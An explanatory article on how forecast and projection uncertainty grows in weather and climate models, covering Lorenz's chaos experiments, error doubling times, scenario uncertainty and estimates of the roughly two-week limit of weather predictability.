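# How uncertainty grows with the projection horizon in climate models, and how ranges of impacts are communicated

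## Weather, climate and what a projection claims

A climate model is a computer program that calculates how the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land surface change over time. Weather services use similar programs to forecast the coming days. Research centres use climate models to simulate decades and centuries, and to estimate how temperature and rainfall would respond if people kept adding greenhouse gases to the air. Forecasts of particular days lose most of their usefulness after a week or two, yet engineers and governments base plans on projections for the 2080s from the same kind of program.

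In its answer to a frequently asked question, *What is the Relationship between Climate Change and Weather?* (2007), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, says that projecting average weather fifty years ahead is a different and much easier problem than forecasting weather patterns a few weeks ahead. The problems are different, but projection is easier only in part. It avoids the main difficulty of weather forecasting but has others, chiefly errors in the model and the fact that nobody knows how much people will emit.

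### What a climate model computes

Take the atmosphere alone. Brayshaw (2018), in *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability*, gives 192 by 120 by 30 points as a possible size for the grid. At each point the program stores the wind in three directions, the temperature and the water vapour, and for each column of air it stores the pressure at the surface. That comes to about 3.5 million numbers, which together make up the state of the model. The state from which a run starts is its initial condition. Equations for motion, heat and the conservation of mass then turn the state at one moment into the state a short step later. In its barest form the calculation is

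x(t + δt) = x(t) + F(x(t), f(t)) · δt

where x is the state, δt the time step and F the rate of change that the physics gives. The letter f stands for forcing, meaning any outside influence on the climate's energy balance, such as added carbon dioxide or a volcanic eruption. With a half-hour step, a simulated century takes about 1.75 million repetitions.

On a grid of this size, neighbouring points on the equator lie some 210 km apart. Thunderstorms and most clouds are smaller than that, so modellers represent them by parameterisation. A simplified formula estimates the combined effect of the small processes in a grid box from quantities that the model does calculate, for example cloud cover from temperature and humidity. A finer grid would need fewer of these formulas but much more computing. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, estimated that halving a model's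 resolution could make it run perhaps ten times faster, which implies that doubling the resolution could slow it by a similar factor. He also distrusted formulas that fit the available measurements well, because all the standard measurements come from a warm period between ice ages and the fit might fail in another climate.

The equations in F are non-linear. The IPCC's *Annex VII* (2021), the glossary of its sixth assessment, calls a process non-linear when cause and effect are not simply proportional. In the atmosphere, the main source of this non-linearity is advection, the transport of air and its properties by the wind. If wind of speed u blows along a line on which the temperature T varies, it changes the temperature at a fixed point at the rate −u · ∂T/∂x. Both the wind speed and the temperature gradient can change, and because the rate is their product, doubling both makes the temperature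 change four times as fast.

Wind, temperature and pressure also affect one another. The wind carries heat, which changes the temperature. Temperature changes alter the pressure, and pressure differences drive the wind. An error in the wind at one grid point therefore causes an error in the temperature at a neighbouring point one time step later, and soon an error in the wind elsewhere. Lorenz thought advection, the transport of heat and other properties by the wind, was the most important cause of the instability that drives two nearly identical states of the atmosphere far apart.

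AI weather models now provide a second way to get from today's state to tomorrow's. Each is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, which its developers train on decades of reconstructed past weather until it can produce the next state from the present one. A forecasting centre makes this reconstruction, called a reanalysis, by running one fixed version of a physical model over the past and continually correcting it towards the observations, which gives a record without gaps. Most current AI weather models learned from ERA5, according to *Reanalysis* (2026) by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 is ECMWF's own reanalysis and reaches back to 1940 on a grid of about 30 km.

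A reanalysis is still an estimate. When Storm Egon crossed the Channel in January 2017, instruments measured a top gust of 40.6 metres per second. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, report a maximum of 32.7 in ERA5 and 38.7 in its successor, ERA6. The new reanalysis has a 14 km grid and better physics, and its first data should appear towards the end of 2027.

### One path and the statistics of many states

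Lorenz defines weather as the complete state of the atmosphere at one instant. Climate is the statistics of many such states. A model run traces a path through the possible states. The weather at any instant is a single point on that path, and the climate describes where the path tends to go and how often.

Lorenz defined climate over "a long but finite time span", because climate defined over an infinite span could never change. He saw no single correct length. The usual convention, which the IPCC takes from the World Meteorological Organization, is 30 years.

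The seasons show the difference. People in Toronto know that July will be warmer than January, even though no one can say what the temperature will be at noon on the twentieth of next month. A single day's temperature depends on the positions of particular weather systems, and forecasts of those positions lose accuracy within weeks. The gap between summer and winter depends on the energy arriving from the Sun, which changes by a large amount on a known schedule. The IPCC also uses this comparison, and adds one from life insurance. No one can predict the age at which a particular man will die, but the average for men in industrialised countries is about 75.

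Both comparisons make projection look easier than it is. Actuaries have millions of death records, and anyone over ten has lived through several winters, but no one has measured the weather of a world with twice the carbon dioxide. Its statistics have to come from a model and include that model's errors. Brayshaw warns that relationships fitted to past observations may be a poor guide once conditions move outside the historical range.

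### Ranges and odds

Climate statistics come mostly as averages and ranges, and a small invented example covers the terms. Suppose ten runs of one model, alike except for tiny differences at the start, give the following mean temperatures for a particular future winter in one town: 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 7 °C. The average is 4 °C. The standard deviation measures how far the results typically lie from it. Take each result's distance from 4, square it, average the ten squares and take the square root. The squares add up to 40, their average is 4, and the standard deviation is 2 °C. (Statisticians often divide by nine here instead of ten, which hardly matters once there are many runs.)

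A percentile is the value at or below which a given percentage of the results lie. A 5–95% range covers the middle 90% of results, leaving out the lowest and highest twentieths. These ten runs are too few to give such a range directly, because a twentieth of ten runs is half a run. The common remedy is to assume a shape for the probability distribution, a curve under which the area between any two temperatures is the probability of a result between them. For the bell-shaped normal curve, the 5–95% range extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the average, here from 0.7 to 7.3 °C. None of the ten runs produced a winter that averages below freezing, but the same curve gives a 2.3% chance of one, a figure that depends heavily on the assumed shape.

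If forcing raises the average winter temperature by 2 °C and the standard deviation stays the same, the chance of a winter above 8 °C rises sevenfold, from 2.3% to about 16%, and the chance of one below freezing drops to roughly 0.1%. Like these figures, a projection describes odds and does not identify which particular winters will be mild.

### Two kinds of predictability

Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction, and his names for them are still used. A prediction of the first kind is about what will happen at a particular time, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal or the next century colder than this one. A prediction of the second kind is about how the climate's statistics would differ under other conditions, regardless of the order in which individual states occur. Lorenz gave the example of a doubling of carbon dioxide, and added that predicting its effects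 becomes a prediction of the first kind only if someone also predicts that the doubling will happen.

The use of these terms has changed slightly since Lorenz, who intended both for climate. *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019), a review of the field, applies "first kind" to any forecast that small errors in the starting data can spoil, including weather forecasts. *Reservoir Computing as a Tool for Climate Predictability Studies* (2021) links the first kind to internal variability, the fluctuations that the climate system produces by itself, and the second to the response to external forcing. In terms of the formula above, predictability comes from knowing the initial state x(0) in the first kind and the forcing f in the second.

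Brayshaw demonstrates both with a toy model, again by Lorenz, that has three variables instead of millions. If an observer knows two of the variables to within one unit and cannot measure the third, the runs that fit those measurements soon differ by around 30 units, which makes them nearly useless as a forecast. Brayshaw then adds a small constant push to the equations and runs the model for a long time. The path is as erratic as before, but the share of time it spends at each value shifts visibly, so the push has a predictable effect on the system's statistics even though its individual states cannot be predicted.

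This works only if the long-run statistics do not depend on the starting state. Lorenz called a system transitive if it has a single set of long-run statistics, and intransitive if it has two or more, in which case chance perhaps decides which set prevails. He was most troubled by a third possibility, an "almost intransitive" system, which keeps one set of statistics for a very long time but eventually changes to another, as the Earth may do with glacial and interglacial climates. When he wrote, nobody knew which class the Earth belonged to, and models were far too slow to settle the question.

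He concluded from this that the more predictable the climate is in the first sense, the harder it is to predict in the second. If a slow ocean pattern makes the coming decades foreseeable, those decades are unrepresentative, and one simulated century is too small a sample to isolate the effect of carbon dioxide. The remedy is to run the simulation until its starting conditions no longer influence it and then continue, or, as modelling centres now do, to simulate the same century many times.

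Many practical forecasts fall between the two kinds. Brayshaw points out that the lower atmosphere changes within days, so seasonal forecasters can predict only its statistics months ahead. The ocean surface, soil moisture and snow cover change slowly enough that their starting values still affect conditions months later. Forecasters predict how these slower parts will actually change, and then the odds of various kinds of weather given those changes.

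### What a projection claims

The IPCC distinguishes climate predictions from climate projections. A prediction starts from a particular state of the climate and estimates how the climate will actually evolve over a season, a year or a decade. A projection is the simulated response to a scenario, which is an assumed future path of emissions and land use. It is therefore a claim about what the statistics of the climate will be if emissions follow that path. One cold winter does not refute it, because cold winters still have some probability. Emissions lower than those in the scenario do not refute it either. Testing a projection requires comparing the statistics of the observed climate with those the model produces for the forcing that actually occurred.

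Researchers usually attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, which describes the scenarios for the newest round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. They argue that assigning probabilities would require subjective judgments that are not widely shared in the research community. They require only that each scenario be plausible, with a non-negligible likelihood, though they expect the highest and lowest paths to be less likely than those in between.

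A scenario can become implausible as events unfold. The 8.5 in SSP5-8.5, the highest scenario of the previous round, is its approximate forcing at the end of the century, the extra energy flowing into the climate system in watts per square metre. Van Vuuren and colleagues now judge its emissions implausible, because renewable energy has become cheaper, countries have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly than the scenario assumed. The new range is narrower at both ends. According to a preliminary estimate in the *cmip7 scenarios explainer* from the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which runs the project, warming exceeds 1.5 °C at some point even on the lowest path, and could still pass 4 °C by 2100 on the highest.

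The new scenarios also assume that climate change does no damage to the economies that produce the emissions. They leave this damage out because other researchers calculate it afterwards from the model runs. The assumption matters most on the hottest paths.

Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, sort the uncertainty of projections into three parts:

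- **Starting state:** small differences at the start lead to different sequences of warm and cold years, so internal variability makes the climate at any given future date uncertain.
- **Model:** modelling centres build and tune their models differently, and the models respond differently to the same forcing.
- **Scenario:** future forcing depends mainly on emissions that people have yet to decide on.

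Lehner and colleagues compare the size of the three sources of uncertainty, but they caution against treating the average over all scenarios as a best estimate. Without probabilities for the scenarios, there is no basis for considering that average more likely than any single scenario, or for assuming that the scenarios are equally likely.

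## How small differences in the starting state grow

Lorenz discovered by accident how much the starting state matters. Around 1960 he was running a simple weather model with twelve variables to test whether statistical formulas could forecast its output. To look more closely at one stretch of a run, he stopped the computer, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted the simulation. An hour later the computer had simulated about two months of weather, which looked nothing like the weather in the original run.

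*Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) reprints Lorenz's account of repeating part of a computer weather simulation. The new numbers at first matched the old ones, then differed in the last decimal place, then in the place before that. The differences doubled about every four simulated days, and by some point in the second month the two runs no longer resembled each other. Lorenz, who had first suspected a weak vacuum tube, traced the differences to rounding. He had restarted the simulation from printed numbers with only three decimals, while the computer calculated with more.

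Rounding alone can explain the timing. Rounding to three decimals causes an error of at most 0.0005. If the model's variables were close to one in size, the error had to grow about 2,000-fold to dominate the result, which takes eleven doublings, or 44 days. Nothing in the model was random, so the unrounded numbers would have reproduced the original weather exactly. Mathematicians call this growth of small differences sensitive dependence on initial conditions. A system is chaotic if it has this property, stays within bounds and never settles into a repeating cycle.

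### Lorenz's three equations

Lorenz then looked for the simplest system that behaves like this, and in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) he described one with three variables. They describe a layer of fluid that overturns in rolls because it is warmer at the bottom than at the top. X is the strength of the overturning, and its sign gives the direction. Y is the temperature difference between the rising and the sinking fluid. Z measures how far the overturning has distorted the temperature profile from a steady decrease with height.

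dX/dt = −σX + σY

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

| Term | Effect |
|---|---|
| −σX | Friction slows the rolls. |
| σY | Warm fluid rises and cool fluid sinks, which drives the rolls. |
| rX | The rolls lift warm fluid from the bottom and bring cool fluid down from the top, which increases the temperature difference. |
| −Y | Heat conduction reduces that difference. |
| −XZ | Mixing has evened out the middle of the layer, so the rolls add less to the temperature difference. |
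| XY | The rolls carry heat upwards, which distorts the profile further. |
| −bZ | Conduction restores the profile. |

The products XZ and XY come from advection and make the system non-linear. Lorenz notes that without such terms, constant heating would eventually lead to a constant response. He set σ to 10 and b to 8/3. The constant r is the strength of the heating relative to the level at which overturning begins. Steady rolls become unstable when r exceeds 24.74, and Lorenz chose 28.

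In Lorenz's run, the fluid turned one way for a long time, in oscillations that slowly grew, then reversed and kept reversing at irregular intervals. On a plot of X, Y and Z, the path circles one of two points, each representing steady rolls in one direction, and occasionally crosses to the other. This two-lobed shape, like a butterfly's wings, is the Lorenz attractor, the set of states on which the system ends up from almost any start.

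### How a difference spreads

Take two runs of this system whose states differ by small amounts x, y and z. Subtracting one run's equations from the other's, and ignoring products of small differences, gives

dx/dt = −σx + σy

dy/dt = (r − Z)x − y − Xz

dz/dt = Yx + Xy − bz

These equations link the variables, so an error in one soon causes errors in the others, even if those were measured perfectly. After 25 steps of the run that Lorenz published, X was 5.4, Y was 11.5 and Z was 2.4. Suppose a second run has the same values at that point, except that X is 0.01 higher. After one more time step of 0.01, the difference in X has shrunk to 0.009, but the runs now also differ by 0.0026 in Y and 0.0012 in Z.

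How much a small difference changes the next step depends on the current values of X, Y and Z, because they appear in the coefficients. By step 95 of the same run, Z had risen to 27.5, so r − Z was only 0.5. The same extra 0.01 in X would then have changed Y by 0.00005 in one step, about a fiftieth of the earlier change.

Coupling also carries errors from place to place. Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven characterization of spatiotemporal chaos using ensemble reservoir computing*, work with a ring of sites, each of which holds one number. At every step site i takes the value

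x(i, n+1) = (1 − ε) f(x(i, n)) + (ε/2) [f(x(i−1, n)) + f(x(i+1, n))]

where n counts the steps, f(x) = 1 − ax² and ε is the strength of the coupling. With ε at 0.2, a site gets 80% of its new value from itself and 10% from each neighbour. A difference at one site reaches the two neighbours after one step and the sites beyond them after two. With ε at zero it would never leave its own site, however chaotic that site was. Coupling does not guarantee growth everywhere, though. At a lower value of a, some sites freeze while others keep changing, and the frozen ones remain easy to forecast.

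### The rate of growth

Lorenz noticed that each peak of Z in his three-equation system almost exactly determines the next. He idealised the relationship with two straight lines. Let M be the height of a peak on a scale from 0 to 1. If M is below one half, the next peak is 2M. If it is above one half, the next peak is 2 − 2M. Here are two sequences that start 0.001 apart:

| Step | First sequence | Second sequence | Difference |
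|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.368 | 0.032 |
| 7 | 0.400 | 0.528 | 0.128 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.144 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.224 | 0.576 |
| 11 | 0.400 | 0.448 | 0.048 |

The difference doubles at every step up to the seventh, when the two values land on opposite sides of one half. After that, the difference rises and falls irregularly, because the rule keeps both values between 0 and 1. Motter and Campbell compare this combination of stretching and folding to a baker kneading dough.

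While the difference is still small, its growth is exponential:

d(t) ≈ d(0) e^(λt)

The distance d between the two states changes over time as d(t) = d(0)e^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Setting d(T) = 2d(0) gives e^(λT) = 2, so the doubling time T is ln 2/λ, or about 0.693/λ. An exponent of 0.35 per day means a doubling time of about two days. If λ is negative, small differences die out.

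Strictly, the exponent describes an infinitely small difference over an infinitely long time (Vannitsem 2017, *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions*). A system with three variables has three exponents, one for each independent direction of stretching or shrinking, and the largest soon dominates the growth of a typical difference. Differences in the other directions can shrink very fast. During one circuit of a lobe in Lorenz's system, a small cloud of starting points stretches into a thin filament and loses more than 99.99% of its volume, so the error that matters is the one along the filament.

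### Why growth stops

Two runs of a weather model cannot drift apart forever, because the weather stays within bounds. Once the runs have lost all resemblance, they differ on average as much as two states picked at random from the same season. That level is saturation. The simplest law that combines exponential growth with a ceiling is the logistic law

dE/dt = aE(1 − E/E_max)

where E is the average error, E_max is its saturation value and a is the growth rate of small errors. When E is tiny, the bracket is close to one and the error grows exponentially. As E approaches E_max, the bracket goes to zero and growth stops.

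Let R = E/(E_max − E), the error divided by the room it has left to grow. Substituting this into the law gives dR/dt = aR, so R keeps doubling every ln 2/a days even while the error levels off. If the doubling time is two days and the initial error is 1% of saturation, R starts at 1/99 and has to reach 1 for the error to reach half of saturation. This 99-fold increase takes 6.63 doublings, or 13.3 days.

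An initial error ten times smaller, at 0.1% of saturation, reaches the same level after 19.9 days. The better measurements add 6.7 days, and each further tenfold improvement would add about 6.6 days.

| Day | Error from 1%, logistic | Error from 0.1%, logistic | Error from 1%, if doubling never slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 8 | 14% | 1.6% | 16% |
| 12 | 39% | 6% | 64% |
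| 16 | 72% | 20% | 256% |
| 20 | 91% | 51% | 1,024% |

In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, Lorenz (1982) tested whether real forecasting models behave this way, using forecasts that ECMWF had already made for 100 winter days. A forecast made yesterday for today differs slightly from today's best estimate of the actual weather. ECMWF had run the same model forward from both, so Lorenz could track how the difference grew without running the model again. He measured the difference in the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 km up.

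The smallest differences, about 25 metres, took 3.5 days to double. Larger ones grew proportionally more slowly and seemed to level off at around 110 metres. Fitting the logistic law gave a doubling time of 2.4 days for very small errors. The two doubling times are consistent because a 25-metre error is already 23% of the saturation level, and the law implies that an error of that size takes 3.6 days to double.

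More realistic models have tended to give shorter doubling times. Lorenz lists four days for his own 28-variable model of 1965, five days for the first global models and three days for a more detailed one in 1969. When he corrected the ECMWF forecasts for their errors in average and variability, his estimate fell from 2.4 to 2.16 days. He attributed the shorter time of 1.85 days for the Northern Hemisphere alone to winter, when weather systems there are most active. He calculated that, at that rate, halving the error of a one-day forecast should extend the range of useful forecasts by about two days.

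The logistic law is a convenient assumption, and Lorenz admitted that other curves would fit his data about as well. The choice of law affects the estimated exponent. Bednář, Raidl and Mikšovský, in *Recalculation of error growth models' parameters for the ECMWF forecast system*, fitted six laws to ECMWF forecasts from 1986 to 2011 and got exponents from 0.21 to 0.50 per day, or doubling times between 3.3 and 1.4 days. They rejected the law with the lowest exponent because it fitted poorly. They could not calculate the exponent of so large a model directly, so they calibrated the other estimates on a much smaller system whose exponent they could compute. The calibrated estimates ranged from 0.32 to 0.41 per day, a doubling time of roughly two days.

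Forecasters still use the method. *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)* (Magnusson, 2026) applies it to recent ECMWF forecasts and uses the same error-growth model to discuss machine-learning forecasts.

### Why an average rate can mislead

A doubling time of two days is an average over many kinds of weather. In his 28-variable model, Lorenz found that how fast small differences grew depended strongly on the starting weather pattern.

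The climate physicist Tim Palmer illustrates this with the three-equation system in a figure in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024). The figure shows a small ring of starting points on the attractor, which represents all the states that fit an imperfect measurement. A ring that starts in one region moves along without growing. A ring that starts lower down stretches into a banana shape and then a boomerang, and it becomes unclear whether the system will cross to the other lobe. A ring that starts almost midway between the lobes splits, with some points going to each side. The equations and the size of the initial error are the same in all three cases.

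Slingo and Palmer (2011) conclude in *Uncertainty in weather and climate prediction* that predictability is "itself both variable and predictable". Weather services estimate the predictability of each day's forecast by running an ensemble.

A local exponent measures growth over a limited time from a particular state. Lei and colleagues define it as

λ_local = (1/Δt) ln(d(t + Δt)/d(t))

and estimate the time until the error reaches a tolerable maximum D as (1/λ_local) ln(D/d). Suppose, to take invented numbers, that half of all starting states have a local exponent of 0.2 per day and the other half 0.5. The average is 0.35, the familiar two-day doubling. If a forecast is useful until its initial error has grown twentyfold, the average exponent gives 8.6 days. The forecasts from the calmer states actually last 15 days and the others only six, so the average describes neither group.

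The average also understates early growth. *Characterization of the long-time and short-time predictability of low-order models* reports that errors in the three-equation system at first grow faster than exponentially and settle to the exponential rate only after about 1.25 time units. A circuit of one lobe takes about 0.7 units, so this early phase lasts nearly two circuits. *Prediction Errors and Local Lyapunov Exponents* points out that measured early growth also depends on which variables researchers include in the error and how they weight them, so two groups studying the same model can report different doubling times.

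In a system with fast and slow parts, the largest Lyapunov exponent may be of little use for the forecasts people want. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem*, by Boffetta, Giuliani and colleagues, describes a fast Lorenz system coupled to a slow one. Errors in the fast part quickly saturated and then stopped contributing to the growth of the total error. The largest exponent describes the growth of very small errors, so it was a poor guide to how long the coupled system remained predictable. The atmosphere also has fast and slow parts, such as thunderstorms that develop in hours and large low-pressure systems that develop over days.

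How much this matters for real forecasts is less clear. Vannitsem reports that local exponents vary less as the resolution of an atmospheric model increases, so a model with only three variables may exaggerate the contrast between starting states. Some contrast remains, however. *The hammam effect* cites evidence that a persistent, nearly straight westerly jet stream is easier to forecast than the change to such a flow from a blocked one, in which a stationary weather system diverts the wind.

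An error's position and pattern matter as well as its size. Mu, Duan and Qin (2025), in *Disillusionment and rebirth of deterministic weather forecasting and climate prediction*, point out that errors grow much faster in regions of moist, rising air than in stable ones. They argue that more observations won't necessarily improve a forecast, since extra measurements in an insensitive region may have almost no effect.

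### What chaos leaves predictable

Chaos of the kind in the 1963 equations sets no fixed limit on how far ahead a forecast can reach. Mu and colleagues stress that a forecast for any chosen date, a month or a year ahead, is possible in that system if the initial error is small enough. But if errors double every two days, extending useful forecasts by 30 days requires an initial error about 33,000 times smaller, and extending them by a year requires one roughly 10^55 times smaller.

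Even so, a smaller initial error always extends the forecast by some time. Palmer contrasts this with Lorenz's 1969 proposal that the real atmosphere may have a forecast limit that reducing the initial error cannot extend. Lorenz's question about a butterfly in Brazil and a tornado in Texas referred to this later idea, although most popular accounts connect it with the three equations.

Sensitive dependence does not make the long-run statistics unpredictable. Lorenz also started runs from points far from the attractor, and they soon joined it. The fluid reverses at different times in two such runs, but over a long enough time it reverses equally often in both. His accidental rerun was no worse a guide to the long-run statistics than the original. Motter and Campbell explain that a computed path, even with its rounding errors, stays close for a long time to some exact path from a slightly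 different start. Both of Lorenz's printouts therefore showed weather that the model could produce.

The statistics can still change if the conditions do. According to Slingo and Palmer, varying the strength of an outside push on the same equations changes how often the system visits each lobe, but not the number or shape of the lobes. A much stronger push might create new lobes. They leave open whether the build-up of greenhouse gases is strong enough to do the equivalent in the real climate and produce weather regimes that do not exist today.

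## Whether weather has a fixed forecasting limit

Lorenz argued for a fixed limit in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969). He argued that in some fluids, unlike in his three-equation system, two almost identical states become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, and that shrinking the initial difference does not lengthen that time. If the atmosphere is such a fluid, better instruments and computers cannot make it possible to forecast the weather of particular days beyond a certain horizon.

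Meteorologists distinguish two limits on weather forecasting. The practical limit is how far ahead present systems can forecast with skill, and it lengthens as models and observations improve. The intrinsic limit, the subject of Lorenz's 1969 argument, is how far ahead anyone could forecast with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect data.

### Errors that pass from eddies to storms

Errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in turbulent eddies smaller than a cloud double faster still. Under the equations of fluid motion, motions of all these sizes affect one another, so an error in an eddy alters the cloud around it, and the altered clouds eventually shift the whole low-pressure system.

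Palmer turns the argument into a sum. Suppose that instruments measure the atmosphere perfectly. A forecast will still go wrong, because the model treats the air inside each grid box as uniform, and in the best global models the boxes are about 10 km wide. Suppose also that this model forecasts low-pressure systems well for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes confines the error to smaller eddies, but if errors in those eddies double twice as fast, the improvement buys only half of another seven days. The next halving buys a quarter, and so on:

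7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Doubling the resolution once extends the forecast to 10.5 days, doubling it five times extends it to 13.8 days, and doubling it ten times extends it to 13.99 days. Lorenz roughly estimated that each doubling takes ten times as much computing. At that rate, the last five doublings would require 100,000 times as much computing and add about five hours to the forecast.

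The seven days and the factor of one half are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple, so the sum is an illustration of how a limit can arise, not an estimate of the real one. Because the equations contain no randomness, a forecast with no error at all could extend to any length, but any error, however small, leaves the same finite horizon. Mathematicians call this a singular limit. When Palmer wrote in 2024, nobody had established whether the equations of fluid motion have this property. The question is related to a Clay Mathematics Institute prize problem on whether those equations always have smooth, unique solutions.

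### Why the energy spectrum matters

The sum is finite only if errors grow faster at each smaller size, which depends on how the wind's energy is divided among eddies. The energy spectrum E(k) gives the energy at each wavenumber k, the number of waves that fit into a given distance, so a large k means small eddies. Such eddies have a size of about 1/k and a speed of about √(kE(k)). Dividing size by speed gives the time they take to turn over:

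τ(k) ≈ 1/√(k³E(k))

Lorenz used a time proportional to this one as the time an error takes to pass between eddies of one size and eddies twice as large, according to *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024).

In ordinary three-dimensional turbulence, E(k) falls as k to the power −5/3, so τ falls as k to the power −2/3 and each halving of the eddy size multiplies τ by 0.63. The times add up to a finite total, 2.7 times the first one. Using 0.63 instead of one half in Palmer's example moves the horizon from 14 days to 19. If E(k) falls as k to the power −3 instead, τ is the same at every size, so each halving adds the same amount of time and there is no limit. A limit therefore exists only if the slope is shallower than −3, and its length depends on details that this simple sum leaves out.

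The real atmosphere has both slopes. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) put the change at about 400 km, with the steep slope at larger scales and the shallow one at smaller scales. A model too coarse to simulate the shallow part therefore lacks much of what Lorenz's argument depends on.

Errors can also start at large scales. A spectrum with a slope of −3 has 1,000 times as much energy per unit of wavenumber in waves 4,000 km long as in waves 400 km long. An error with 0.1% of the long waves' energy, or about 3% of their wind speed, is therefore as large as the error from knowing nothing about the short waves. In several simulations, errors grew at all scales at once, without first saturating at the smallest. If the atmosphere behaves this way, a small relative error in the large-scale pattern harms a forecast as much as small-scale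 errors do, and measuring every small eddy would not help much. This weakens the case for focusing on small-scale errors more than it weakens the case for a forecasting limit, because nobody can measure the large scales exactly either.

### Where the two weeks came from

The familiar estimate of two weeks is older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues. In one of the first global models, errors had doubled in five days, and extrapolating from that suggested a limit of about two weeks.

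At that rate an error grows sevenfold in two weeks, so the two-week estimate is consistent with a starting error of about a seventh of the saturation level. A starting error ten times smaller would have extended the limit by more than 16 days. A constant doubling time therefore implies a practical limit that depends on the quality of the data, but no intrinsic limit that better data could not extend. In Lorenz's 1969 model, the largest scales became unpredictable after 16.8 days, which is a similar limit but arises for a different reason.

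That model was also very simple. It had no dissipation and no baroclinic instability, the process by which low-pressure systems draw energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles. Vonich and Hakim consider the model a good illustration but a poor basis for an estimate, and add that Lorenz later accepted the criticism. He had been careful from the start, and *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* quotes him as "somewhat reluctant to name a maximum range of predictability" without a safety factor. It also quotes Joseph Smagorinsky, an early builder of global models, who concluded from his own experiments that the limit for large weather systems was "at least 3 weeks".

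### Estimates from physical models

Modern estimates come from twin experiments, in which researchers run one model from nearly identical states and measure how long the runs take to lose all resemblance. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) used the ECMWF forecasting model, which then had a 9 km grid and more than 900 million grid points. The researchers ran two ten-member ensembles for 20 days from each of six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one ensemble, the starting states differed by about as much as ECMWF's actual uncertainty about the atmosphere. In the other, the differences were a tenth as large, which corresponds to 1% of the error energy. All runs used the same equations, so model error did not contribute to the differences between them.

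| | Present-day starting error | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the error energy | nearly 100-fold | nearly 10,000-fold |
| Saturation | 10–12 days | 14–15 days |
| Useful forecast | about 10 days | 13–15 days |

By convention, forecasters call a forecast useful if its predicted pattern of departures from normal has a correlation of at least 60% with the pattern that occurs.

Forecasts for 8 January 2016 illustrate saturation. Much of northern Europe was more than 5 °C colder than normal that day, and the 15-day forecast missed the cold. Another run, whose starting state differed from the first by only a tenth of the present uncertainty in starting conditions, predicted that northern Europe would be slightly warmer than normal and most of the United States extremely cold.

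Zhang and colleagues fitted the error growth with a logistic law that has one extra term:

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error energy as a share of its saturation value, and a is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems. The new term b stands for errors that small-scale processes such as thunderstorms keep supplying from below. With b above zero, the error grows even if ε starts at zero. Invented values show the effect. Let a be 0.7 per day and b either zero or 0.001 per day, and count the days until ε reaches one half:

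| Starting error energy | Days if b = 0 | Days if b = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.01% | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| 0.0001% | 19.7 | 9.3 |
| 0 | no limit | 9.3 |

The real fit behaves the same way. When Zhang and colleagues set the starting error in their equation to a ten-billionth of saturation, the curve was almost the same as for a tenth of today's error. Reducing the starting error beyond that tenth might extend forecasts by only hours or minutes.

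The limit also depends on the size of the weather feature. In the runs with the reduced starting error, the error saturated in less than three days for features under 200 km across, less than five days for those under 400 km and less than ten days for those under 1,000 km. For large weather systems, much of the possible gain would come from the first reductions in starting error. According to the same runs, cutting present starting errors by about 20% could extend useful forecasts by a day, and halving them could add two days.

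Other physical models give broadly similar results. Zhang and colleagues could run only one pair of ten-day simulations with an American model on a 3 km grid, and its errors grew at rates within the range of the ECMWF runs. The atmospheric scientist Falko Judt ran a high-resolution twin experiment in which small events such as thunderstorms made the two runs diverge. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2019) reports that the runs had lost all predictive connection after 17 days. Judt concluded that perfect observations would allow almost perfect daily forecasts for six or seven days, but that accurate daily forecasts a month ahead are not a realistic goal. Vonich and Hakim, summarizing such work, write that errors plateau at 17 days in the mid-latitudes and beyond 20 in the tropics.

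Selz and Craig tested the limit more directly with ICON, a physical model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. They varied the starting differences between runs from the full present uncertainty down to a thousandth of it, and measured how long the differences took to grow to a quarter of their saturation level. Down to about a tenth of the present uncertainty, each reduction by a given factor lengthened this horizon by the same amount. Below that, the gains shrank and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact number depends on the threshold chosen, but the levelling-off matches Lorenz's prediction.

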